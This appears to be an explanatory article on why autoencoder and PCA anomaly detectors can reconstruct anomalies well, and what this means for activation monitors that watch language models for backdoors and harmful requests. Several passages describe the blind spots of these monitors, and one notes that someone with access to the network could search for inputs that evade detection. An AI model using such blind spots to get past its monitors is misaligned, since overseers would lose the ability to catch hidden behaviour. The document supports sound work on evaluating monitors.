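# Autoencoders That Reconstruct Anomalies, and What This Means for Monitors of AI Activations

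## How reconstruction error is used to detect anomalies in data and in activations

Anomaly detection means finding examples that don't belong with the rest of the data, such as a fraudulent payment, a cracked part on a production line, or an intruder's traffic on a network. Useful collections of anomalies are often unavailable, because anomalies are rare or because new ones differ from earlier ones. A common approach, called one-class classification, is to fit a model to normal data only and treat whatever fits badly as suspect. One of the most popular models for this is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code.

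Using reconstruction error to detect anomalies assumes that a network trained only on normal data will reconstruct abnormal data badly. This is often true, but sometimes the network reconstructs an anomaly almost perfectly and the detector misses it. Researchers now apply such detectors to the activations of language models, hoping to detect hidden or harmful behaviour, so it matters whether the same failure occurs there.

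### From an autoencoder to an alarm

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into the code. The decoder h turns the code back into n numbers, the reconstruction x̂ = h(g(x)). Training adjusts both parts until the average difference between inputs and reconstructions is as small as possible across the training data. For a single input this difference is the reconstruction error, most often the mean squared error:

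error(x) = (1/n) · Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

An autoencoder with a large enough code could copy every input to its output. Normal and anomalous inputs would then both have a reconstruction error near zero, and *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) points out that such a network could not detect anomalies. Most autoencoders therefore have a bottleneck, usually a code with far fewer numbers than the input, which forces the network to use regularities in the training data. In Michelucci's examples, a network with a code of 64 numbers rebuilt 784-pixel images of handwritten digits well, but one with a code of 8 numbers rebuilt a 4 as a 9.

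Michelucci trained the 64-number version on 60,000 digits, added one picture of a shoe to 10,000 new digits, and computed the reconstruction error of all 10,001 images. The shoe had the highest error, 0.062, because what the network had learned about digits was of little use for reconstructing a shoe. The next highest, 0.022, belonged to a badly written digit that might be a 4 or an unfinished 9. The demonstration shows how the method works but doesn't give a success rate, since it used only one shoe, which looks very different from a digit. Michelucci also warns that an autoencoder with a different architecture may flag different outliers.

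An input is flagged as anomalous when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, usually set at a high percentile of the errors on normal data. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of the training errors, so 5% of the training examples would themselves be flagged. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024), which concerns the Mars rover Curiosity, uses the 99.9th. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms.

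A detector produces a false positive when it flags a normal input and a false negative when it misses an anomaly. Marques, Swersky and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* that normal examples held back from training give a direct estimate of the false positive rate, but estimating the false negative rate requires further assumptions about what anomalies look like. One technique scatters artificial anomalies evenly around the normal data and counts how many the detector accepts as normal. With 100,000 artificial points, this technique is accurate only up to about 15 or 20 dimensions, while the language-model data discussed below have thousands.

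### A worked example with a missed anomaly

Suppose two pressure gauges sit on the same pipe. In normal operation they show nearly the same value, anywhere between 0 and 10 bar. An autoencoder with a code of one number can reconstruct these readings very well by storing their average and outputting it for both gauges. For readings a and b, its error is then ((a − b)/2)². Suppose the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of the error on normal data, which is 0.2.

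| Readings (bar) | In truth | Code | Rebuilt as | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.2 | normal | 2.1 | 2.1 and 2.1 | 0.01 | passed |
| 8.0 and 8.4 | normal | 8.2 | 8.2 and 8.2 | 0.04 | passed |
| 6.0 and 5.4 | normal | 5.7 | 5.7 and 5.7 | 0.09 | passed |
| 4.0 and 5.0 | normal | 4.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 0.25 | false positive |
| 3.0 and 7.0 | broken gauge | 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 4.00 | caught |
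| 50 and 50 | dangerous pressure | 50 | 50 and 50 | 0.00 | false negative |

The detector easily catches the broken gauge but misses the pipe that is about to burst, which has the lowest error of the six inputs. The network has learned that the two readings agree, and nothing in its training prevents that rule from holding at 50 bar. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because one low enough to flag the last row would also flag every other row.

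An autoencoder can reconstruct some anomalies well, a problem called unwanted reconstruction. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a comparison of detectors for simulated control tasks, lists this as the main limitation of autoencoders. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that for linear networks, these anomalies can lie arbitrarily far from the training data.

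Because results depend so much on the threshold, researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing one. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The table has four normal and two abnormal inputs, which form eight abnormal-normal pairs. The broken gauge outscores all four normal inputs and the dangerous pressure outscores none, so the AUROC is 4/8, or 0.5. This is the same as guessing, even though the detector easily catches one of the two anomalies. Adding a second overpressure, 60 and 60, lowers the AUROC to 4/12, or about 0.33.

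An AUROC below 0.5 means that abnormal inputs tend to score as more normal than the normal ones. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a paper for clinicians, recommends reversing the direction in which a diagnostic test with such a result is read. This works when the right direction is known, but it is a poor fix for an anomaly detector. Reversing the gauge detector would catch the overpressure, but it would also pass the broken gauge and flag the readings that agree best. Finding out that the score needs reversing also requires labelled anomalies, which the method was meant to do without.

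### PCA and Mahalanobis distance

The gauge autoencoder is linear, meaning it only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. Its classical counterpart is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which normal data vary most, keeps the first few and discards the rest. Bouman and Heskes draw on an older result that a fully trained linear autoencoder, on data centred at zero, keeps the same directions as PCA. PCA is a convenient model of the whole problem because its reconstruction error is easy to interpret. The error is the squared length of the part of the input that lies along the discarded directions, divided by n. Moving an input along a kept direction, however far, doesn't change the error. In the gauge example, PCA keeps the direction in which both readings rise together and discards the one in which they disagree.

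Mahalanobis distance uses the same directions but needs no reconstructor. It measures how far an input lies from the mean of the normal data, with each direction scaled by how much normal data vary along it. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write its square as

Δ² = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ

where yᵢ is the displacement from the mean along the i-th PCA direction and λᵢ is the variance of normal data along it. The sum runs over every direction, kept or not. Give the gauges a mean of 5 bar each, a variance of 18 along the shared direction and 0.1 across it (figures that fit the threshold above). The overpressure then scores 225 and the broken gauge 80, while the highest normal input scores about 5. Both anomalies stand out.

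A detector can sometimes discard directions without losing accuracy. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried to detect pictures of house numbers using the internal features, 512 numbers per image, of a classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They measured each image's distance from the mean of the nearest class, which gave an AUROC of 0.939 with all 512 directions. The nine leading directions, which hold about 70% of the variance, gave 0.881, and the other 503 gave 0.941. Nearly all the useful signal was available in directions along which normal data vary little. PCA computes its reconstruction error from those directions, so a PCA detector would have measured that signal on this task. It would still miss an anomaly that moved only along the leading nine.

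Mahalanobis distance can also miss anomalies, because it models normal data as a single cloud around one mean. If normal data form two separate clusters, an input in the gap between them can get a very low anomaly score. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. Their autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.705, while Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649.

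### Monitors that read activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers in a mid-sized model. These vectors are the model's activations. An activation monitor is a detector that takes them as input instead of the model's output. It adds little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. These monitors come in three kinds.

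The most established method is a classifier, usually called a probe, trained on labelled good and bad cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe computes a score from the activations in a middle layer, and a score above the threshold triggers a countermeasure. The best probes did about as well as a language model prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work contributed to probes now running in Gemini. However, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and attacks that adapted to the probe still often succeeded.

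A distance score needs only normal activations. One estimates their mean and variances and flags whatever lies far away, typically by Mahalanobis distance.

A reconstructor also trains only on normal activations, but it learns to output a copy or a prediction of them, and its error is the anomaly score. PCA and autoencoders both work this way. So does the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), which trains a publicly available model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looks for prompts where the two models' activations still differ. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) includes tests of PCA, autoencoders and Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Llama-2, an open language model.

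A probe can miss an attack unlike anything in its labeled data, and a distance score can miss a harmful activation that lies in the middle of the normal ones. Of the three kinds of monitor, only a reconstructor depends directly on abnormal inputs being hard to reconstruct, so only a reconstructor can miss an anomaly because it reconstructs inputs too well.

### Why do without examples of bad behaviour

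Probes work well, so the main reason to use the other two kinds is that labels are sometimes missing. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) give the examples of new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and kinds of harm that nobody had thought to label in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. Backdoors are a stronger example. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Someone who receives a tampered model from a third party does not know the trigger, so they cannot collect examples of the behaviour.

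Doing without labeled anomalies weakens detectors by varying amounts. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), backdoor attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 9.4% of the time against a detector with no triggered examples, and 5.6% of the time against the best classifier that had them. Chen and colleagues found a larger difference. They fitted detectors to the activations of six language models on safe text and tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. A linear probe with access to unsafe examples reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, while Mahalanobis distance, without them, reached 0.76 to 0.91. Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal data close to a single point and scores inputs by their distance from it, fell to 0.39 on two of the models, meaning that it ranked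 unsafe inputs as more normal than safe ones more often than not.

Even the fairly high AUROCs somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. On Llama 3, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.91, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, it caught only 41% of the unsafe cases, while the probe caught about 90%. Text can also be unfamiliar without being harmful. When Chen and colleagues added two new sources of harmless text to the test, the AUROC of one of their own distance-based detectors dropped to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. Using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data brought it back above 0.96. A few labels therefore help a great deal, but they aren't available for an unknown backdoor.

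A reconstructor can also miss an anomaly because it rebuilds it well, a problem called unwanted reconstruction. The evidence for this comes mostly from images and tables of measurements. Activations are a different sort of data, with thousands of dimensions produced by a network that was trained for another purpose. If a backdoor or a harmful request pushes activations in directions that normal text hardly uses, a reconstructor will rebuild them badly and the monitor will flag them. If it only pushes them further along familiar directions, or combines those directions in a new way, the reconstructor may rebuild them very well. The method alone doesn't determine which will happen, so whether unwanted reconstruction also occurs on activations, and how often, is an empirical question.

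## Autoencoders that reproduce points far from their training data

Bouman and Heskes give the most detailed account of why autoencoders reconstruct anomalies. They start with PCA, where simple algebra shows the failure, and work up to the kind of network used on images. They assume throughout that the training data contain no anomalies. This rules out an obvious explanation for missed anomalies, since earlier researchers had found that autoencoders readily learn to reconstruct any that slip into the training set.

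In the worst case, an input far from all the training data has a reconstruction error no higher than the lowest error on any training example. Any threshold low enough to flag that input would also flag the entire training set.

### The proof for PCA

Write an input x as a row of n numbers, with the mean of the normal data already subtracted. PCA keeps d directions, where d is smaller than n. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The code is xV, which gives the input's position along each kept direction. The reconstruction is

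x̂ = xVVᵀ

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Because the columns of V have length 1 and meet at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so multiplying by it changes nothing.

For any list c of d numbers, the point a = cVᵀ lies in the retained subspace, the flat surface that the kept directions span (a line if d is 1, a plane if d is 2). Its code is aV = cVᵀV = c, and decoding c gives cVᵀ, which is a again. The reconstruction error is therefore zero, however large c is.

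The proof also has to show that such a point can lie far from the normal data. Take a training example x, whose projection onto the subspace is p = xVVᵀ, and move from p to a = p + cVᵀ. The step from x to p is at right angles to the subspace, while the step from p to a stays inside it, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖c‖²

The reconstruction error at the point a is still zero, however large ‖c‖ is. Moving a away from one training example might bring it closer to another, so Bouman and Heskes start at the outer edge of the projected data and move outwards, which eventually takes a far from every example.

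Suppose the normal data lie on the line from (0, 0) to (10, 10). PCA keeps the single direction (1, 1)/√2. The point (100, 100) has the code 200/√2, about 141.4, and multiplying that by (1, 1)/√2 gives back (100, 100), with an error of zero. (Subtracting the mean first changes the code but not the result.) The point (6, 4) is only 1.4 units from the line, but PCA rebuilds it as (5, 5), with an error of 1. The detector therefore scores (6, 4) as more suspicious than (100, 100), which is 127 units from the nearest normal example. The detector in the gauge example missed the dangerous pressure of 50 and 50 bar for the same reason.

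Randomly chosen points rarely have zero error. If PCA keeps 64 directions of a 784-pixel image, a random direction has on average about 92% of its squared length in the 720 discarded directions. A large random disturbance would therefore get a high error, and the detector would catch it. But real anomalies aren't random, and some, like the excess pressure, follow a direction that PCA keeps.

### Linear autoencoders

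A linear autoencoder multiplies the input by one matrix to get the code and by another to get the reconstruction. Extra linear layers make no difference, because several multiplications in a row amount to one. At the best possible solution, the encoder matrix is VC, where C is some invertible matrix that rescales or mixes the numbers in the code, and the decoder matrix is C⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

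VCC⁻¹Vᵀ = VVᵀ

which is the same operation that PCA performs. The zero-error points are therefore the same too.

For the two gauges, the network's code was the average of the readings, whereas PCA's would be their sum divided by √2. The codes differ only by a constant factor, which the decoder reverses.

Most networks also have bias terms, which are constants added at each layer. In an appendix, Bouman and Heskes prove that the best biases subtract the mean of the training data before encoding and add it back after decoding. This shifts the retained subspace so that it passes through the mean, and the rest of the proof still holds. The result assumes that training has reached the best solution. If training stops slightly short of it, the network may reconstruct distant points with a small error that grows with distance.

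### Why ReLU networks extrapolate

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and the most common source of nonlinearity is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an autoencoder for the same normal data between (0, 0) and (10, 10) uses the ReLU of the sum of the two coordinates as its code, and its decoder outputs half the code for each coordinate. Every normal point has a sum of at least zero, so the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged and the network reconstructs the point perfectly. The same happens at (100, 100), where the error is again zero. The point (−100, −100) has a negative sum, so its code is zero and the network reconstructs it as (0, 0), with an error of 10,000. The detector can therefore flag (−100, −100) but misses (100, 100).

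Bouman and Heskes argue that larger ReLU networks behave in a similar way. Each unit either passes its input through (on) or outputs zero (off). As an input moves away from the data, units eventually stop switching on or off, and the network becomes a fixed linear function. If this function returns points along some direction nearly unchanged, the network will reconstruct anomalies in that direction. This is an explanation of what they observed rather than a proof for all ReLU networks.

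Reconstruction error can still grow with distance from the training data. If the linear function stretches each outward step by 2%, its output is off by 0.2 units after 10 units and by 20 units after 1,000. The error stays at zero only if the encoder and decoder match exactly, and training does not enforce that match outside the data. A trained ReLU network may therefore have only a limited region of low error beyond its data, unlike a linear network, whose low-error region extends without limit.

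Bouman and Heskes looked for such regions by training small autoencoders with a one-number code on artificial two-dimensional data. Each dataset had 100 points per cluster, and they counted an error below 0.1 as near-perfect reconstruction. With a single round cluster, a ReLU network had an area of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder matched less well, but the error was still worryingly low in places.

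When the data lay along a noisy, banana-shaped curve, the low-error areas outside the data were even larger. A deeper network, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units on each side of the code, fitted the curve better but still extrapolated, with low error in areas outside the data.

### Why sigmoid networks fail between clusters

A sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response that levels off for very high and very low inputs. Once an input is far enough from the normal data, moving it further barely changes the units' responses. The reconstruction therefore stays near the edge of the normal data, and the error grows as the input moves away. On the single cluster, the sigmoid autoencoder worked as hoped, with a low-error region that covered the full extent of the data but did not extend beyond it.

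Two separate clusters caused a different problem. A single number has to encode both clusters, and the decoder's output moves from one to the other as that number changes. Where the sigmoid units for one cluster overlap with those for the other, their outputs blend, and the network can reproduce points in the gap. Bouman and Heskes found a band of unexpectedly low error across this gap. This wasn't the worst case they had defined, because no point in the band had a lower error than all the normal data. But a substantial part of the band had a lower error than many normal points. The ReLU network also reconstructed an area between the clusters well, probably because some of its units had hardly changed during training.

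Bouman and Heskes generalise from these results by dividing activation functions according to smoothness. They say that functions with a kink, like the ReLU, suffer most from extrapolation, while smooth ones like the sigmoid generally behave better but make deep networks harder to train. The more relevant property is probably whether a function levels off for large inputs, as the sigmoid does. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, becomes almost exactly linear for large inputs, so it should extrapolate much as the ReLU does.

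One possible fix is to check the code as well as the reconstruction error. The code of (100, 100) lies far outside the range of normal codes, so a Mahalanobis distance computed on the codes would easily catch it. Mahalanobis distance is weaker against an anomaly in the gap between two clusters. An anomaly can also have the same code as a normal example, since the encoder maps many inputs to each code. The distance between codes could not detect that anomaly, though a high reconstruction error might. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code space don't always work in practice.

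### Searching for anomalies among handwritten digits

Bouman and Heskes tested whether the problem also occurs on real images by training a convolutional autoencoder on some of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. A convolutional network slides small patterns of weights, called kernels, across an image. Theirs had two convolutional layers in the encoder and two in the decoder, with ReLUs throughout except for a sigmoid at the output, which kept pixel values between 0 and 1. They limited the code to two numbers, partly to rule out the identity shortcut, in which a network with too large a code copies whatever it receives.

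A two-number code also makes it possible to search the whole neighbourhood of the normal data. Bouman and Heskes laid a grid over the code space, decoded each grid point into an image, and passed that image through the autoencoder to measure its reconstruction error. They then looked for decoded images that had very low error but were not normal digits.

The first network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. It placed the 4s and 5s in separate parts of the code space, with the 7s between them. The search found a patch of very low error at around (−4.2, −5.2), outside the area the normal digits occupied. The image decoded from that point shares some strokes with the training digits but doesn't look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47.

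The second network trained on 0s and 1s, two classes that are easier to separate. The search found a very small area of low error where the two classes meet, at (0.535, −0.353). The decoded image mixes features of a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error on normal digits was 1.61.

| Training digits | Constructed anomaly | Its error | Lowest error on normal digits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
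| 4, 5 and 7 | strokes from several digits, outside the normal codes | 0.014 | 8.47 | about 600 |
| 0 and 1 | a blend of 0 and 1, where the classes meet | 0.022 | 1.61 | about 73 |

Bouman and Heskes call these errors mean squared errors, but they must be sums over all the pixels in an image, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a mean per pixel could never exceed 1. This doesn't affect the ratios. In both cases the constructed image meets their definition of the worst case, since its error is below that of every normal digit.

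### How much the digit experiments establish

The experiments show that these anomalies exist, but they can't show how often they would occur in a detector's inputs. Bouman and Heskes found them by searching for them, and their search method makes very low errors more likely. Every candidate was an image the decoder had just produced, so the network could certainly output it. Real handwriting varies in ways that two numbers can't describe, which is why even the best-reconstructed 4, 5 or 7 had an error of 8.47. Part of the gap between 0.014 and 8.47 comes from this difference between decoded and real images. It would be fairer to compare the constructed anomalies with ordinary 4s, 5s and 7s also produced by the decoder.

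Naturally occurring anomalies may be easier to detect. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and used the other digits as anomalies. They got an AUROC of 0.866, which is far better than guessing, but many abnormal digits still ranked below normal ones.

Bouman and Heskes report that the effect also varied with which digits they treated as normal and with the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights. In some runs they could not easily find any low-error region outside the data. In others, such a region disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Two detectors with the same design and training data could therefore have different blind spots, and so could one detector saved at two points in training.

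Some of these low-error regions were harmless. In the network for 0s and 1s, one lay at the edge of the 1s, where there were few training examples. The image decoded from it was a steeply slanted 1, which is unusual but still a 1, so a good detector should accept it. An autoencoder that reconstructed only inputs like its training data would cause false alarms on every new style of handwriting. Some generalisation beyond the training data is therefore desirable, but training on reconstruction error alone doesn't distinguish the slanted 1 from the blend of 0 and 1.

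Bouman and Heskes answer that the inconsistency makes the problem worse. A user who has only normal data can't accurately judge whether a network will fail on future inputs, because a network that will fail and one that won't may reconstruct the normal data equally well. Catching a few known anomalies doesn't show that the network is reliable either, since it may miss other kinds entirely.

This reply is persuasive, but it applies to every detector built without examples of anomalies. A Mahalanobis detector also has blind spots, but an autoencoder's are harder to predict. We can specify in advance which inputs will have a low Mahalanobis distance, whereas the low-error regions of a nonlinear autoencoder depend on chance details of training.

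As a partial check, Bouman and Heskes recommend that users search a trained network for inputs that it reconstructs too well, as in the digit experiments. With 100 steps along each axis, a grid search is practical for a two-number code, which needs 10,000 trials, but not for a 64-number code, which needs 10¹²⁸. For larger codes, they suggest an optimisation method that starts from some code and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction makes the anomaly more effective at evading detection. Anyone with access to the network who wanted to evade the detector could do the same.

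Such a search can prove that a network has a blind spot, but it can't prove that the network has none. Someone also has to judge whether each input the search finds is abnormal. A person can tell a slanted 1 from a meaningless blend of digits at a glance, but nobody can tell by looking at a list of 4,096 activations whether it represents something a language model would normally compute.

### A proof that autoencoders detect anomalies

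A later theoretical paper, *Two-Layer Convolutional Autoencoders Trained on Normal Data Provably Detect Unseen Anomalies* (Chen and Liu, 2026), seems at first to contradict these findings. To explain why reconstruction error so often works as an anomaly score, Chen and Liu analysed how the kernels of a small convolutional autoencoder change during training. Each kernel responds most strongly to image patches that resemble its weights, and the network builds its reconstruction from the kernels it has learned.

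Chen and Liu explain this using what they call the cone sets of features. A cone is a region that fans out from the origin around some direction. They prove that during training the cone sets of the normal features absorb the kernels, so the kernels end up more closely aligned with the features of normal data than with those of anomalies. An anomaly then gets a larger reconstruction error, because the network has to build it from kernels that fit it poorly. Experiments on artificial data agreed with the theory. On real data, Chen and Liu visualised the training process and saw the pattern expected from the theory, which is weaker evidence than a count of real anomalies caught would be.

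The result assumes a two-layer convolutional autoencoder trained only on normal data. It also assumes that anomalies contain features that align less well with the kernels than normal features do, since this difference produces the gap in error. This second assumption is reasonable for a shoe among digits or a scratch on a smooth metal surface, but less so when an anomaly consists of familiar features that are unusually strong or combined in an unusual way. For example, the point (100, 100) is perfectly aligned with normal data along the direction (1, 1).

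The two results therefore don't conflict. Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder reconstructs some distant anomalies perfectly, while Chen and Liu prove that a two-layer convolutional autoencoder reconstructs anomalies with poorly aligned features worse than it reconstructs normal data. One detector can do both, as it did with the broken gauge and the dangerous pressure. Neither result implies that an autoencoder gives a high error to every input unlike its training data. The algebra rules this out for linear networks, and the constructed digits are evidence against it for convolutional ones.

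### Which anomalies a network can reproduce

Yamaç and colleagues offer a geometric way to tell the two cases apart. They consider a network's range, which is the set of all outputs it can produce, and make the idealised assumption that the network rebuilds each input as the nearest point in that range. An anomaly then has zero error if it lies inside the range and a positive error if it lies outside. Detection therefore depends on how far the range extends beyond the normal data.

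Suppose there are two kinds of normal data, which lie on perpendicular lines. One kind has the form (t, 0, 0) and the other has the form (0, t, 0), where t can be any number. A linear network that reproduces both (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) must also reproduce their sum, (3, 3, 0), because a linear function maps the sum of two inputs to the sum of their outputs. For the same reason, it reproduces every point in the plane that contains the two lines. The anomaly (0, 0, 3) is outside the plane and gets an error of 3, but (3, 3, 0) gets an error of zero even though it belongs to neither kind of normal data. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness, since the join is the smallest flat space that contains every kind of normal data.

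In principle, a nonlinear network can avoid this by learning to output only points on the two lines. It would rebuild (3, 3, 0) as (3, 0, 0) or (0, 3, 0), with an error of 3. But ordinary training doesn't particularly favor such a narrow range, because the training objective measures errors only on normal examples, and a network that can produce the entire plane does just as well on those as one that can produce only the lines. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) likewise notes that a low error on normal examples is not generally enough for an autoencoder to identify anomalies.

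This geometry explains the interpolation failure well, since a blend of two normal groups lies in their join. Extrapolation is harder to prevent. If the normal examples only had values of t between 0 and 10, a network that had learned exactly the two lines would still return (100, 0, 0) unchanged. The network would catch that point only if its range ended where the normal data end.

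## Narrow bottlenecks, wide bottlenecks and training on perturbed inputs

A network that takes the identity shortcut copies whatever it receives, including anomalies, so its range is as wide as possible. It reconstructs its training data perfectly but cannot detect anomalies. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in a single network trained on many kinds of normal object. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) attributes it to the variety of the normal data, which leads the network to generalise to patterns it has never seen.

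The usual protection is a bottleneck, but researchers disagree about how narrow it should be and whether an autoencoder needs one at all. Another approach is to keep the code fairly wide and train the network not to copy deliberately altered inputs.

### Matching the code to the information in normal data

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that a code of the right size rules out the shortcut and makes more elaborate remedies unnecessary. They treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion. Given either scan, an ideal autoencoder would return the healthy one, so the reconstruction error for an abnormal scan would be the lesion alone. But training only teaches the network to return its input, and it uses only healthy scans, for which that is the correct output.

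They prove two propositions, one of which concerns copying. Suppose the layer before the code has D numbers and the code has d. The encoder's last step multiplies by a matrix W₁ with D rows and d columns, and the decoder's first step multiplies by a matrix W₂ with d rows and D columns. To copy every input, the network needs

W₁W₂ = I

where I is the identity matrix. This amounts to D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution when the equations outnumber the unknowns, which happens when d is less than D/2.

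Two of the three conference reviewers questioned this step. Cai and colleagues replied by citing the rule for systems of linear equations, but these equations aren't linear because they multiply unknown weights together. The conclusion is still correct, and a simpler argument proves a stronger version. Multiplying by W₁ leaves at most d independent directions, and W₂ can't restore the lost ones, so copying every input is impossible whenever d is less than D.

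A network that can't copy everything may still copy a particular anomaly. A PCA detector that keeps 64 of 784 directions easily meets the condition, yet it reproduces any input made up only of those directions. Cai and colleagues also saw narrow networks reconstruct some abnormal regions, and their other proposition addresses this.

It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) measures how much information X carries on average, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much information X and Z share. Write Xₙ for a normal image, Xₐ for an abnormal one and Z for the code. An optimal autoencoder should then satisfy

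I(Xₙ; Z) = H(Xₙ)  and  I(Xₐ; Z) = H(Xₙ)

The left-hand condition requires the code to keep everything about a normal image, because the decoder needs it to rebuild the image. The right-hand condition requires the code of an abnormal image to keep information about the healthy part but not the lesion. Ordinary training enforces only the left-hand condition, so Cai and colleagues recommend reducing the entropy of the code until it matches that of normal images, most simply by using fewer numbers in the code.

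One reviewer objected that a large abnormality such as pneumonia may not leave the healthy image intact underneath. Cai and colleagues answered that entropy describes the whole collection of images, so individual scans don't affect the result. A more serious difficulty is that a code computed from a normal image can't contain more information than the image itself, so the entropy of normal codes is never too high. The important quantity is how much else the code could carry for an abnormal image, and normal data don't reveal it. The number of entries in the code is only a rough guide, since a single entry can take any value. The gauge autoencoder needed only one number for normal readings, but that number could carry a reading of 50 bar as well as one of 5.

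The experiments support the practical advice better than the theory. Cai and colleagues used two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two sets of brain MRI slices (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). They shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels, trained only on healthy ones, and varied the size of the code. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
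|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

On every dataset, AUROC rose and then fell as the code shrank. The best code size was 4 for both X-ray datasets, 32 for Brain Tumor and 16 for BraTS2021. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger best sizes for MRI to the greater variety of healthy slices, which come from different depths in the head. This is plausible, but they leave measuring the entropy of both kinds of image to future work.

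With its best code size, the plain autoencoder matched or beat three more elaborate methods at ranking whole images on all four datasets. But Cai and colleagues picked that size from the evaluation results, while the other methods kept a code of 16. When every method used a code of 16, the plain autoencoder came last on RSNA, scoring 0.675 against 0.696 for the best alternative. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the size this way is undesirable. It also requires labelled anomalies, and the wrong size can lower the score considerably. A code of 4, which is ideal for the X-rays, loses 0.16 on Brain Tumor.

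### Autoencoders without a bottleneck

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, tested the belief that an autoencoder without a bottleneck will learn to copy its input. They removed the bottleneck in two ways, by making the code at least as large as the input and by adding skip connections, which carry the output of encoder layers to the decoder, bypassing the code.

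Their best-known result comes from the pair of datasets that Kamoi and Kobayashi used, with small photographs of objects (CIFAR) as normal data and house numbers (SVHN) as anomalies. The best model with a bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.696. The best without one had 0.849 in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 0.857. Both were ensembles that average the errors of ten networks. The table below shows the results of these ensembles on two pairs of image datasets. It also shows the average over all kinds of autoencoder and all tasks, including those that used medical records and industrial sensor readings.

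| Design | Objects against house numbers | Clothing against handwritten digits | Average over all models and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small code, no skip connections | 0.696 | 0.985 | 0.825 |
| Small code, skip connections | 0.849 | 0.920 | 0.866 |
| Large code, no skip connections | 0.699 | 0.977 | 0.835 |
| Large code, skip connections | 0.838 | 0.928 | 0.867 |

Nearly all the improvement on house numbers came from the skip connections. Enlarging the code raised the AUROC by only 0.003, probably because the networks with large codes still had a bottleneck. In the image encoder that Yong and Brintrup list, a layer of 100 units comes immediately before the code, and the decoder mirrors it. A code of 3,072 numbers computed from 100 numbers can't carry more independent information than those 100.

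Better evidence about width comes from a mathematically derived model with infinitely many units in every layer and no skip connections. It scored 0.771 on the house numbers. On data from an industrial forging process, however, it scored 0.717, well below the ordinary networks with small codes, which scored between 0.817 and 0.847.

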